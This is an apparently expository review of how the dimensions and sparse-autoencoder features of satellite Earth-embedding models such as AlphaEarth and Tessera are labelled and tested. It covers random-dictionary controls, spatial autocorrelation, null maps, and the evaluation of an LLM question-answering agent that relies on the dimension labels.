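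This doesn't work if the variables themselves follow bell curves. The version of ICA that Benson and colleagues used also produces uncorrelated components, so it can't return both temperature and moisture when the two are correlated.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) represents each embedding as a sum of patterns, where neither the patterns nor their amounts can be negative. The patterns therefore cannot cancel each other out, which favours patterns that resemble parts, such as the water and the forest in a square that contains both. AlphaEarth's values can be negative, so Benson and colleagues first subtracted each dimension's minimum.

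### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. It has two steps:

z = S(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b

Here e is the embedding and ê is its reconstruction. The code z has one entry, or feature, for each direction in the dictionary. Benson and colleagues' main models have 1,024 features. The function S sets most entries to zero, and each remaining value is that feature's activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the squared error |e − ê|².

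Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for water, (−0.6, 0.8) for cities and (−0.6, −0.8) for crops. The encoder takes the dot product of the embedding with each direction, and S keeps only the largest.

| Land | Embedding | Water | Cities | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| City | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
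| Crops | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.28 | 1 |

The embedding's first dimension is −0.6 for both cities and crops, so it can't separate them. Rotating the embedding can't give each of the three kinds of land its own axis, because there are only two axes. The sparse code has a separate feature for each kind.

However, the sparse code can lose information. A square with 60% water and 40% crops has the embedding (0.36, −0.32). Its dot products with the features are 0.36, −0.47 and 0.04, so only the water feature stays active. The reconstruction is (0.36, 0), which leaves out the crops. Allowing more active features would reduce the error but make the code less sparse.

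Benson and colleagues trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder. The first uses a ReLU and penalizes the sum of the activations. The second, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each training batch, so that each pixel has, for example, 16 active features on average. The third, a Matryoshka autoencoder, does the same but is also trained to reconstruct the embedding from only the first fifth of the features in its dictionary, which encourages those features to capture broad patterns.

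### How many concepts does each feature follow?

Benson and colleagues used 2024 embeddings for 210,000 patches of land around the world, each 640 metres wide. About 100,000 patches were for training and another 100,000 for testing. They compared the features with 14 maps, mostly of land cover, land use, soils and landforms, and sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups. The water group, for example, includes lakes, rivers and reservoirs.

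To test a feature against a class, they calculated the probability that a random pixel of the class has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. This score, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. Low values can mark a class as well as high ones, so a score of 0.3 counts as 0.7. A feature aligns with a class if it scores at least 0.65, and with a group if it aligns with any class in the group. This threshold is lenient, because if the values inside and outside a class follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.65 means their averages are only about half a standard deviation apart.

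Rotating AlphaEarth's axes towards the greatest variance helps only a little. The median raw dimension aligns with 12 of the 20 groups, and the median principal component with 9. Rotation helps more with some other embeddings, lowering the median from 9 groups to 4 for Tessera and from 7 to 2 for OlmoEarth, another satellite model.

Sparse features look much more specific, but most of them align with no group. The Matryoshka autoencoder has 672 live features, meaning features that separate at least one class slightly better than chance. Of these, 88% align with at most one group, but that includes 80% that align with none and only 8% that align with exactly one.

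These numbers partly reflect how the test works. Groups such as forest and soil contain dozens of classes, and a raw dimension needs to match only one, so it has many chances to align. Some groups, such as wetlands and peat soils, also occur together in nature.

The test is hard for sparse features to pass. If a feature is active on a share a of a class's pixels and a share b of all others, with activations of similar size in both, its AUROC is 0.5 + (a − b)/2. To reach the 0.65 threshold, a must exceed b by at least 0.3. A feature active on a fifth of all glacier pixels and nowhere else would follow a single concept, but its AUROC would be 0.60, so it would not count as aligned with any class.

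With 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels, so it can't cover 30% of any class that takes up more than about 5% of the land. A feature that aligns with no group may therefore respond to something narrower than the groups. It may also follow a concept that the maps lack, or nothing that people would name.

Sparse features are also weaker detectors. For 13 of the groups, Benson and colleagues show the feature that passes the threshold and aligns with the fewest groups. The sparse features they selected align with only one group each, while the raw dimensions align with a median of eight. But the raw dimensions separate their own group better, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75. For mapping cropland, a raw dimension would work better than a sparse feature, and a probe on all 64 dimensions would work better still.

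### What a random dictionary achieves

Benson and colleagues built a control to test whether training makes the features specific. The control is a BatchTopK autoencoder with a frozen dictionary of 1,024 random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder that selects among them. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so if the control matches an autoencoder with a trained dictionary on some score, that score is not evidence that the trained directions represent concepts.

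| Features of AlphaEarth | Concept groups per feature | Variance unexplained with about 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | Median of 12 | 68% |
| Principal components | Median of 9 | 30% |
| Frozen random dictionary | At most one for 89% | 22% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | At most one for 88% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | At most one for 94% | 2.7% |

The frozen dictionary is as specific as the Matryoshka autoencoder, and more of its features align with at least one group (234 against 136). The trained BatchTopK autoencoder is a closer comparison, and a slightly higher share of its features align with few groups than in the frozen dictionary. A higher share isn't necessarily better, though, because it can mean that more features align with no group. The low number of groups per feature therefore follows mainly from sparsity, since almost any feature that is zero on most pixels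 will align with few groups.

The learned directions reconstruct the embeddings much better than random ones do. The BatchTopK autoencoder leaves 2.7% of the variance unexplained, about an eighth of what the random dictionary leaves.

The comparison with PCA is less fair because PCA has to use the same 16 components for every pixel, while an autoencoder can use different features for each. Letting PCA keep each pixel's 16 largest components instead leaves 12% unexplained and closes two-thirds of the gap between PCA and BatchTopK.

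*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides a control from research on language models, comparing trained autoencoders with several partly random ones. A second language model wrote descriptions of the features and used them to predict where the features were active. The descriptions were nearly as accurate for the best random baselines as for trained features (0.87 against 0.90). Baselines also came close when a single feature had to predict a concept (0.69 against 0.72).

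Some of these baselines were only partly random because their directions could move a limited distance from random starting points. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions were worse at changing one fact in a model without changing others, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. The experiments are good evidence that common scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but they don't show that training adds nothing.

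### Features that mark regions

Sparse features also vary over shorter distances than dimensions do. A feature's correlation length is the distance at which the correlation between its values at two places falls to about 0.37. The median correlation length is 1,240 km for AlphaEarth's raw dimensions, 200 to 270 km for the components of PCA, ICA and NMF, and 20 to 33 km for sparse features.

Some sparse features follow local things, such as fields and rivers, which broad climate patterns may obscure in the raw dimensions. A typical sparse feature has 23–32% of its variance within a 640-metre patch, compared with 9% for a raw dimension. But the frozen dictionary has a median correlation length of 23 km, so this local variation doesn't depend on the learned directions either.

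The features that contribute most to the code follow broad patterns. Six Matryoshka features account for 40% of the total squared activation, and for five of the six largest principal components, the closest direction in the dictionary belongs to one of these six. A component has positive values in some regions and negative values in others, but a feature's activation is never negative, so it covers only one end of the component, such as the boreal forests, and is zero elsewhere. This splits a global pattern into regional pieces, which shortens the correlation length without separating a new concept. Benson and colleagues conclude that these large features mainly encode location.

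This makes it hard to tell whether a feature represents a type of land or a region of the world. Three of the Matryoshka features are active mainly on woody vegetation. Of the 2,000 patches where the first is most active, 80% have a tropical rainforest climate. For the second, 91% have a subarctic or continental climate. The third corresponds to dry savanna and shrubland. The three features look like vegetation types that the autoencoder found without labels.

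However, climate changes gradually across the map, so any compact piece of forest tends to have a fairly uniform climate. When Benson and colleagues divided all forest patches among up to six features, the resulting division matched maps of biomes and natural vegetation no better than random compact divisions did. The frozen dictionary also contains features with 98–99% of their top patches in the same three climates, but they cover less of each climate zone. For example, its savanna feature is confined to the Sahel and misses southern Africa, South America and Australia. Training seems to produce features that cover a climate zone more fully, but field data would be needed to tell whether they distinguish vegetation or only regions.

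Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) found similar regional features in location encoders in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on SatCLIP, GeoCLIP and Climplicit, an encoder trained on climate data. Each autoencoder had only as many features as the embedding had dimensions, with about 20 active at each place. The autoencoders explained more than 90% of the variance for SatCLIP and Climplicit. For GeoCLIP, they explained only 52% at places spread evenly over land and 65% at places people photograph.

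Betti and colleagues ranked the features by whether the places where a feature is strongly active look alike in images and lie close together. Among the top features for Climplicit, one is active in the Amazon rainforest and another in Australian deserts. Others mix concepts within one region, such as one that covers both farm fields and deserts in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. Another, examined with photographs instead of satellite images, is active for a wedding canopy and a dance scene in the Middle East.

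The label "desert" would be wrong for the feature that also covers farmland, while "Middle East and Horn of Africa" would describe where it is active but not what it represents. Such features are unsurprising in a location encoder, because its only input is a pair of coordinates and nearby places usually get similar embeddings, whatever is on the ground. A high score for closeness is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents a single concept.

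Benson and colleagues applied the same two scores to AlphaEarth and included a frozen dictionary, which Betti and colleagues did not test. They measured how far each score rose above that of a feature equally active everywhere. The frozen dictionary achieved 83–87% of the trained autoencoders' rise in the image score and 69–81% of their rise in the closeness score. Training consistently raises the averages, but most of the rise comes from sparsity.

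### Do the features follow changes on the ground?

If a feature changes when the land cover at a fixed place changes, location cannot explain that change. Young and Keshav used this to test sparse features, training a separate autoencoder for each region on either Tessera or AlphaEarth embeddings. In Iowa, low values of Tessera's dimension 47 mark corn and high values mark developed land. In the same region, they found a sparse feature for which 91% of active pixels are corn, compared with 45% of all pixels in the tile. On land that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels with this feature active fell from 82% to 5%. On land that stayed corn, the share hardly changed.

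This is much better evidence for a label than a correlation across places, because the climate, soil and location stayed almost the same while the crop changed. It supports the name "corn" within the Corn Belt, where the same feature was the best corn detector on 99 of 100 tiles.

Raw dimensions can find corn and soy about as well as sparse features. The sparse features have median F1 scores of 0.91 for corn and 0.92 for soy. The best raw dimension reaches 0.92 and 0.90 if one chooses its high or low end and its threshold separately for each tile. With one fixed rule for all tiles, the raw scores fall to 0.90 and 0.87, and the sparse features do better on 71 tiles for corn and 98 for soy. The advantage of a sparse feature here is mostly that "active" means the same thing from tile to tile.

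For fires, forest clearing and other disturbances, Young and Keshav labelled groups of features, which they call families. They selected features that were more active on disturbed than on undisturbed land soon after an event, but not before it, and whose response then faded. On later or separate events, the families responded most strongly in the expected year or years 85% of the time. In the three sets of events that used AlphaEarth, the rate was 94% for Canadian fires (typically 20% for random groups of features), 92% for clearing in the Amazon (32%) and 62% for Australian fires (37%).

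The random groups came from the same trained dictionary, so they test only whether the selection of features worked. Applying the same selection to a frozen dictionary would test whether training found meaningful directions. Given Benson and colleagues' results, a frozen dictionary might well contain a usable fire family too.

Young and Keshav also removed the 32 features of a fire family from Tessera embeddings. The accuracy of a probe for burned land fell by 19 percentage points, while probes for slope direction and for trees versus grass barely changed. The drop shows that the family's directions contain much of what the burned-land probe uses. Removing 32 random features had almost no effect, but this comparison is less informative. The fire features were selected because they are active on burned pixels, so removing them changes those pixels more than removing random features does.

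A family's name can also be too specific. Wind damage, bark beetles and logging all remove the forest canopy, and their families share most of their features. Even the features found only in the wind family or only in the logging family responded equally to wind damage and logging. An accurate label for these features would be "sudden loss of canopy" rather than "storm damage".

### Are sparse features the true units?

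Most evidence so far suggests that sparse autoencoders do not recover the true units of a representation, meaning a unique and complete list of concepts that cannot be divided further. Researchers have sometimes hoped they would. That would largely solve the labelling problem, since each label would belong to a feature that exists independently of the method.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they found were nearly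 all common ones.

When all the directions were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery is possible under favourable conditions. AlphaEarth's autoencoders explain more variance than the autoencoders did in the test where some directions were more common than others, but nobody knows what AlphaEarth's true directions are, or whether it has any.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. They found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They suggest choosing the size that suits the task unless someone finds a better way to identify true units.

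Individual features can change between training runs even when the autoencoder's size stays the same. Young and Keshav trained their autoencoder for the region of California's 2021 Dixie Fire five times, from different random starts. A typical feature's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.63, an angle of about 51 degrees. The average direction of the fire family was almost the same in every run, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.96. A label for the family would therefore be more likely to still apply after retraining than a label for one of its features. But this average direction may be close to the difference between burned and unburned embeddings, which requires no autoencoder to compute.

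An average score over all features can also hide problems with the most important ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders for language models and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation tend to be harder to interpret and more redundant. They argue that evaluations should give these features more weight. AlphaEarth's largest features raise a similar concern because they mainly encode location.

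Sparse features are better understood as one useful way to describe the embeddings than as the model's basic units. A feature's label can be accurate, as with corn in Iowa, even if the feature isn't a basic unit.

### Recognising unfamiliar regions

Specific features could help users detect when a model is predicting outside the conditions it learned from. The usual method measures how far a new place's embedding lies from those of the nearest training places. This can fail when one dimension mixes concepts, as in the earlier example of forest and irrigated cropland. Features that respond to only forest or only irrigated cropland should separate the two.

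Benson and colleagues tested this with linear models that predict canopy height or elevation. In each of 88 tests per variable, they left out 1,000 sites around a central point and trained on 12,000 others, often with a wide gap in distance or climate between the two sets. They checked how well a left-out site's distance to its five nearest training sites, measured in either the embedding or the sparse code, ranked the model's errors. The distances gave more weight to features that mattered more for the prediction.

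| Target and embedding | Tests in which the sparse code ranked errors better | Median gain in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy height, AlphaEarth | 77 of 88 | 0.17 |
| Canopy height, Tessera | 75 of 88 | 0.21 |
| Elevation, AlphaEarth | 41 of 88 | 0.00 |
| Elevation, Tessera | 49 of 88 | 0.02 |

The sparse code clearly helped for canopy height but not for elevation. The 88 tests share only 16 central points, so they provide less evidence than 88 independent tests would. Benson and colleagues think the code helped for canopy height because canopy height depends on the type of vegetation, which a few features can mark, while elevation varies within every type of land.

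On AlphaEarth, an untrained random code of the same size and sparsity improved the ranking for canopy height by 0.19, slightly more than the trained autoencoder did. Learned concepts therefore don't explain the autoencoder's gain there. On Tessera, the random code improved the ranking by only 0.07, about a third as much, so training did help.

A better ranking also doesn't determine which places to exclude. When Benson and colleagues left out Europe and predicted canopy height there, the sparse code flagged 526 of 6,910 pixels that the raw embedding accepted, but accepted 271 that the raw embedding flagged. They suggest calculating distances in both the sparse code and the raw embedding, then first checking the places where the two disagree, for instance with field data.

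## When do dimension labels mislead, and how can they be tested?

A dimension's label can summarise a correlation accurately and still mislead, because most uses of the label assume more than a correlation. How much it misleads depends on how it is used.

### Reading a variable from one value

A57's correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation is among the highest in the dimension dictionary. If A57 and rainfall both follow bell curves, and we know only that a place has the median value of A57, there is an 80% chance that its rainfall lies between the 22nd and 78th percentiles for the country. Without A57, the 80% range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so A57 narrows the range but can't replace measuring rainfall.

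A single value can also have more than one meaning. *NeurEO* compared AlphaEarth's dimensions with maps of land cover and elevation around 100 places in the United Kingdom. For each dimension, it averaged small windows of a map, weighting each window by the embedding value at its centre. If the average peaks away from the centre, the dimension depends on what lies to one side of a square.

AlphaEarth's dimension 47 has high values over water and along the northern edges of woods, and low values along their southern edges. (Tessera's dimension 47, which separates corn from developed land, is unrelated.) Someone who labelled AlphaEarth's dimension "water" could mistake the northern edge of a wood for water. Shade may be the link, since the sun in Britain shines from the south, and water and shaded ground both look dark. AlphaEarth's encoder also uses the surrounding pixels, as Benson and colleagues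 point out, so a value can reflect a square's neighbours as well as the square itself.

### Carrying a label to another region

If shade explains the woodland edges, the pattern should reverse in the southern hemisphere, where the sun shines from the north. In New Zealand, the dimension labelled "northern woodland edge" would then mark southern edges.

Labels can also fail within one country. Across the United States, A57 has a correlation of 0.78 with rainfall and −0.70 with elevation. These two values limit the correlation between rainfall and elevation, which can be at most

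0.78 × (−0.70) + √((1 − 0.78²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ −0.10.

This is plausible for the whole country, because much of the high West is dry. But in parts of the Pacific Northwest, the mountains get far more rain than the lowlands. Wherever rainfall increases with elevation, at least one of A57's two national correlations must weaken or reverse, though the dictionary doesn't show which.

A59, the "temperature dimension" of the Great Plains, may have a similar problem. *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?* (Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues, 2026), which reports the land-cover experiments behind the dashboard described earlier, associates its dimension 60 with cropland, grassland and shrubland. If the paper counts dimensions from 1, its dimension 60 is Google's A59, which would fit the earlier suspicion that A59 follows crops rather than temperature within Great Plains neighbourhoods. If the paper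 uses Google's numbering, A59 is instead associated with bare ground, moss and lichen, so this evidence depends on a guess about the numbering.

### Keeping only the "relevant" dimensions

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues recommend keeping only the 2 to 12 dimensions that a land-cover class needs. They report that this shortens classification by 20–80%, and estimate that it could reduce storage by up to 90%. They suggest prioritising A09 and A35 for urban monitoring, and A05 and A27 for mangroves.

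Using only A09 and A35 to identify built-up land, as the urban example suggests, would discard useful information. Built-up land needed five dimensions to reach 98% of full performance. A09 and A35 are the only two of these five that are on no other class's list, but they are not necessarily the most useful. The other three also help to identify classes such as snow or bare ground. Google numbers its bands from 0, so if the study counts from 1, a user who downloads bands A09 and A35 will get the wrong data.

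A fixed list of dimensions may also perform worse than the 98% suggests. In each experiment, the researchers ranked the dimensions for one small region and retrained the classifier on the highest-ranked ones. The published lists instead contain the dimensions that ranked highly most often across all the experiments. The results therefore show that a few dimensions are enough in a typical region, but not that the same few are enough everywhere. A64, the specialist for water, ranked in the top two in only 14% of the water experiments, although that is well above the 3% expected by chance.

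The test pixels came from the same regions as the training pixels, which makes the task easier than mapping a new area. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions' roles may change at a regional scale.

Dropping dimensions can still be sensible when storage or computing time is limited. A user can choose which to keep, without naming any of them, by using labelled data from the area to be mapped and testing the choice on separate parts of that area.

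### Giving labels to a language model

*Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* describes how Rahman used the dictionary in a question-answering system. If a user asks about flood risk in a valley, the system finds the valley's coordinates, takes the nearest of 12.1 million stored embeddings and searches for the ten most similar to it. It also uses keywords to sort the question into one of ten types, such as flood risk or vegetation health, and the type determines which variables to emphasise. A language model then receives the results in a document and writes an answer.

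The document contains the measured or modelled values of the environmental variables, with their units, and interpretations from the dictionary, such as a wet climate for a high value of A57. The label adds little to the rainfall figure if the place is wet. If a place has a high A57 but only 300 mm of rain a year, the label contradicts the rainfall figure, and the model's instructions present the label as a validated relationship.

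The system ranks these interpretations by the absolute value of each dimension, which can favour uninformative dimensions. If a dimension were close to −0.3 almost everywhere, it would rank highly for nearly every place without helping to tell them apart. Ranking each dimension by how far its value at that place is from its average would avoid this.

To evaluate the system, Rahman had four language models take turns writing questions, answering them and judging the answers, with no model judging its own answers. The 360 answers averaged 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 5. Grounding, meaning whether an answer refers to the retrieved data, makes up 25% of the overall score, and scientific accuracy makes up another 25%. The rest is for completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

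The accuracy score depends partly on agreement with the dictionary. Its definition includes, as an example, interpreting A57 in line with that dimension's association with precipitation. The judge received the question, the answer, the coordinates, the year and the question type, but not the retrieved rainfall or the other variables, so an answer that repeated a label where it was wrong could score well. The average accuracy of 3.57 doesn't show that the labels were correct. It also doesn't show that the labels helped, because the answering model had the true values as well.

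The differences in average score between question types, which Rahman sees as indirect support for the system, are no larger than chance would typically produce. Hydrology questions averaged highest, at 3.84, and questions about change over time lowest, at 3.56, a gap of 0.28 that he links to how well the embedding represents each subject. With about 36 questions of each type and a standard deviation of 0.77, ten types with no real difference between them would typically have a gap of about 0.4 between the highest and lowest averages.

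### The agent and its evaluation

Rahman and colleagues later built an agent, a language model that plans its own steps and calls tools to get information. Five of its nine tools come from the earlier system, including one that looks up dimensions in the dictionary. The other four provide results from the geometric analysis, such as a region's leading dimensions or the expected reliability of a search.

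They tested the agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 120 questions, removing different parts of the system. Another language model judged the answers on the same five criteria as before.

| Version | Questions | Overall score | Grounding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools | 120 | 3.79 | 3.78 | 3.81 |
| No geometry tools | 120 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 3.91 |
| No reliability estimates | 120 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
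| Earlier fixed system | 40 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 3.62 |
| Language model without tools | 120 | 3.03 | 1.65 | 3.64 |

The full agent scored 0.76 higher than the language model without tools. About 70% of this gain comes from the grounding criterion, on which a model without retrieved data can hardly score well. Accuracy rose by only 0.17, from 3.64 to 3.81. The retrieved data made answers more specific, but the accuracy criterion seems to distinguish poorly between informed answers and plausible ones.

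Removing the geometry tools raised Sonnet's score by 0.12 but lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, by 0.07. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can make better use of geometric information, but they accept that 0.07 is within the noise for 36 questions. The Sonnet difference is also only about one standard error if we treat the two sets of scores as independent.

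They put more weight on the 12 questions about single locations, where the geometry tools raised Opus's score by 0.58. The standard error is about 0.44, again treating the scores as independent. The overall gain was only 0.07, so the tools must have lowered the score by about 0.18 on average for the other 24 questions. The evidence that the tools help stronger models is therefore weak.

None of these versions removes only the dictionary. Sonnet without the geometry tools could still look up labels, while the version with no tools lost both the labels and the environmental data. A direct test would run the agent with its dictionary, without it, and with the labels shuffled among the dimensions. The judge would need the true values for each place. If the agent scored as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones, the real labels would not be helping. Repeating the test with the environmental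 values hidden would show whether labels help when the agent has nothing better to rely on.

### Why smooth maps correlate by chance

Nearby places tend to have similar values, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. Because of it, two unrelated maps can be strongly correlated. For example, two maps of the United States might each change gradually from high values on one side to low values on the other, in random directions. If the directions happen to be similar, the correlation is strongly positive, and if they are nearly opposite, it is strongly negative. Measuring both maps at a million points gives a very precise value for this correlation but doesn't make the coincidence less likely.

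The usual p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the variables are unrelated and every point is independent. With a million points, any correlation beyond about ±0.003 gives p < 0.001. A small p-value therefore can't distinguish a meaningful correlation from a coincidence between two smooth maps.

Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, calculated how much autocorrelation reduces the information available for training and testing a classifier. An image of n × n pixels in which the correlation extends over r pixels contains roughly n²/r² independent samples. An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with a range of 30 pixels contains about 1,100, instead of a million. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

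The table applies the same rule to the contiguous United States, which covers about 8 million km², to show how much smoothness matters. The correlation lengths are close to those Benson and colleagues found for different kinds of AlphaEarth feature. The last column gives the typical correlation between two unrelated, equally smooth maps.

| Kind of feature | Correlation length | Independent samples | Typical chance correlation |
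|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dimension | 1,240 km | About 5 | 0.5 |
| Principal component | About 250 km | About 130 | 0.09 |
| Sparse feature | About 25 km | About 13,000 | 0.01 |
| One million independent points | None | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

With five independent samples, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so A57's 0.78 would not be significant. Five is probably too low, because the correlation lengths come from worldwide data, which include large differences between continents, and because rainfall can change quickly near mountains. But even with a few dozen independent samples, many of the dictionary's weaker correlations could be coincidences.

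### Null maps

A better test compares the observed correlation with correlations from null maps, which are artificial maps that are just as smooth but unrelated to the variable. Shuffling the values among places does not produce suitable null maps, because it destroys the spatial autocorrelation.

Arthur (2024), in *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data*, demonstrates the difference with French statistics from the 1820s and 1830s. Literacy and desertion from the army correlate at 0.41 across the country's departments. Ordinary shuffling gives p < 0.001, but null maps that keep the original autocorrelation give p = 0.106, so two unrelated maps this smooth would fairly often correlate this strongly. The correlation of 0.49 between wealth and spending on the lottery remains significant after the correction (p = 0.002).

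Arthur's method makes null maps by shuffling a map's values and then rearranging them until Moran's I returns to its original level. Moran's I measures how similar each place is to its neighbours, and is close to 1 for very smooth maps. The method becomes unreliable when Moran's I is above about 0.7. AlphaEarth's dimensions on a 2.75 km grid are probably above this limit, so they need another kind of null map.

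Brain researchers have developed several alternatives, because neighbouring parts of the brain also tend to be similar. One of these, the spin test, treats the brain's surface as a sphere and rotates one map relative to the other, which changes the map's position but keeps its pattern intact. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) applies this test to maps from an AI model. The test is harder to use for land data, because a rotation could move much of the United States into the Atlantic, where there is no land data to compare.

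Matching the variogram is more practical. A variogram shows how the typical squared difference between the values at two places grows with the distance between them. The BrainSMASH software creates random maps with nearly the same variogram as the original. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks*, a study of marmoset brains, used 1,000 such maps for each test. The *neuromaps* software offers nine kinds of null model and uses them by default when comparing brain maps. Tools for labelling embedding dimensions could also use null models by default.

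For the dictionary, the test should also account for choosing the best of 26 variables. One would create 1,000 null versions of A57, compare each with all 26 real variables and record its strongest correlation. If 20 of the 1,000 reached 0.78 or more, the p-value would be (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.021. Using the real variables each time preserves the correlations between them, so one need not guess how many independent variables they amount to.

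### When a dimension follows geography

Passing this test would show that A57 matches rainfall better than a random smooth map would. But A57 could still follow a broad geographical pattern that rainfall happens to share.

AlphaEarth never received coordinates, but its embeddings contain a good deal of information about location. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to predict the locations of 284 European solar farms from their embeddings. They chose solar farms because the panels look much the same everywhere. A linear model using AlphaEarth embeddings had a median error of 144.5 km and a mean error of 180 km.

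Random guessing within the range of the training farms' coordinates is a weak baseline, with a mean error of 1,350 km. Spain has 81% of the farms, so always guessing central Spain would also do much better. A more useful comparison is with predictions from a single pixel of Sentinel-2 imagery, which had a mean error of 392 km, more than twice AlphaEarth's. The result was also significant when Zhang and colleagues moved whole groups of neighbouring farms together in the permutation test, which keeps the local arrangement intact.

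AlphaEarth may represent climate, vegetation and the surrounding landscape, which together reveal roughly where a place is, even if it doesn't encode coordinates explicitly. Training the model to predict temperature and rainfall would encourage this. Labels face nearly the same problem whether location is encoded explicitly or indirectly. If the embedding separates Spain from Britain, some of its dimensions probably do too, and those dimensions will correlate with every variable that differs between the two countries.

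Comparing nearby places can help separate rainfall from broad geography. One could take pairs of places about 30 km apart, subtract one place's values from the other's, and correlate the differences in A57 with the differences in rainfall. Any pattern that changes only over hundreds of kilometres almost disappears from these differences. Following the same places through wet and dry years would hold location constant.

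A weak result would show that A57 is unsuitable for distinguishing a wet valley from a dry one next to it. The label could still be right nationally, because rainfall varies mostly over long distances, so comparing nearby places removes much of the real signal along with the broad geography.

### Tests for the four claims

**Association** requires a correlation stronger than those from the null maps, after accounting for the choice among 26 variables. The size of the correlation should be reported with the p-value, because even a relationship that is certainly real can be too weak to use.

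**Selectivity** requires partial correlations, which measure the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third explains linearly. For dimension A, leaf area L and rainfall P, the formula is

r(A, L | P) = (r(A, L) − r(A, P) × r(L, P)) / √((1 − r(A, P)²)(1 − r(L, P)²)).

A57 has a correlation of 0.78 with rainfall and 0.76 with leaf area. If rainfall and leaf area have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, A57's partial correlation is 0.36 with leaf area after accounting for rainfall, and 0.44 with rainfall after accounting for leaf area. A57 would then follow both. The partial correlation with leaf area would be zero only if rainfall and leaf area had a correlation of 0.76/0.78 = 0.97, which is very unlikely across a whole country. The precipitation label therefore probably fails this test.

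Partial correlations favour whichever variable is measured more accurately. A dimension that follows greenness will also appear unrelated to one greenness index after controlling for another, so near-duplicate variables should count as one concept. Climate labels pose a more basic problem because AlphaEarth infers rainfall from plants, soil and other visible signs. Controlling for all these signs might leave little of the relationship with rainfall.

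A dimension may also follow things that nobody included in the comparison. In the British sample, nine land-cover variables and elevation together explained only 46% of a dimension's variance on average, according to *NeurEO*. Checking a dimension against a short list of variables can show that it isn't selective, but a dimension that passes could still fail with a longer list.

Testing **sufficiency** means comparing a model that uses one dimension with a model of the same type that uses all 64, on the same test places. Both models should be able to fit curves. If A57 alone reached an R² of 0.6 for rainfall and the full embedding reached 0.9, A57 would explain two-thirds as much variance as all 64 dimensions together. If a third model, trained on the other 63 dimensions, predicts rainfall as well as the full model does, A57 is redundant even if it is sufficient on its own.

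**Constancy** has to be tested on the single dimension, in regions not used to fit the model. For example, one could fit the relationship between A57 and rainfall everywhere except the Southeast, then predict rainfall there. The slope and the average both matter, because correlations within each region could be strong even if an A57 value of 0.1 corresponded to 600 mm of rain in one region and 1,100 mm in another.

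The gap between training and test regions should be wide enough to make them nearly independent. Young shows that the gap should grow with the correlation range, and that random test points can make confidence intervals far too narrow. Rahman's 2° blocks don't provide such a gap because they often border training blocks. With correlation lengths of hundreds of kilometres, the United States has room for only a few separate test regions. It would be more convincing to choose the labels in the United States and test them on other continents.

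A test of constancy should report each region separately, because averages can hide failures in individual regions. When Zhang and colleagues left out one country at a time, AlphaEarth's mean location errors were 157–189 km for the United Kingdom but 884–1,515 km for Romania, although the Romanian figure is very uncertain because the country had only two farms.

### A random-rotation control

A dimension could pass the test for association simply because the whole embedding contains a lot of information about rainfall. To check whether the original axes are special, one can multiply all the embeddings by a random rotation matrix and repeat the labelling procedure on the 64 new axes.

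For ordinary correlations, this control is cheap. If C is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, c lists their covariances with rainfall and σ is rainfall's standard deviation, the correlation between rainfall and the axis w is

w·c / (σ √(wᵀCw)).

One can therefore test thousands of rotations without processing the million embeddings again. One has to recalculate rank correlations from the data, but a smaller sample would be enough.

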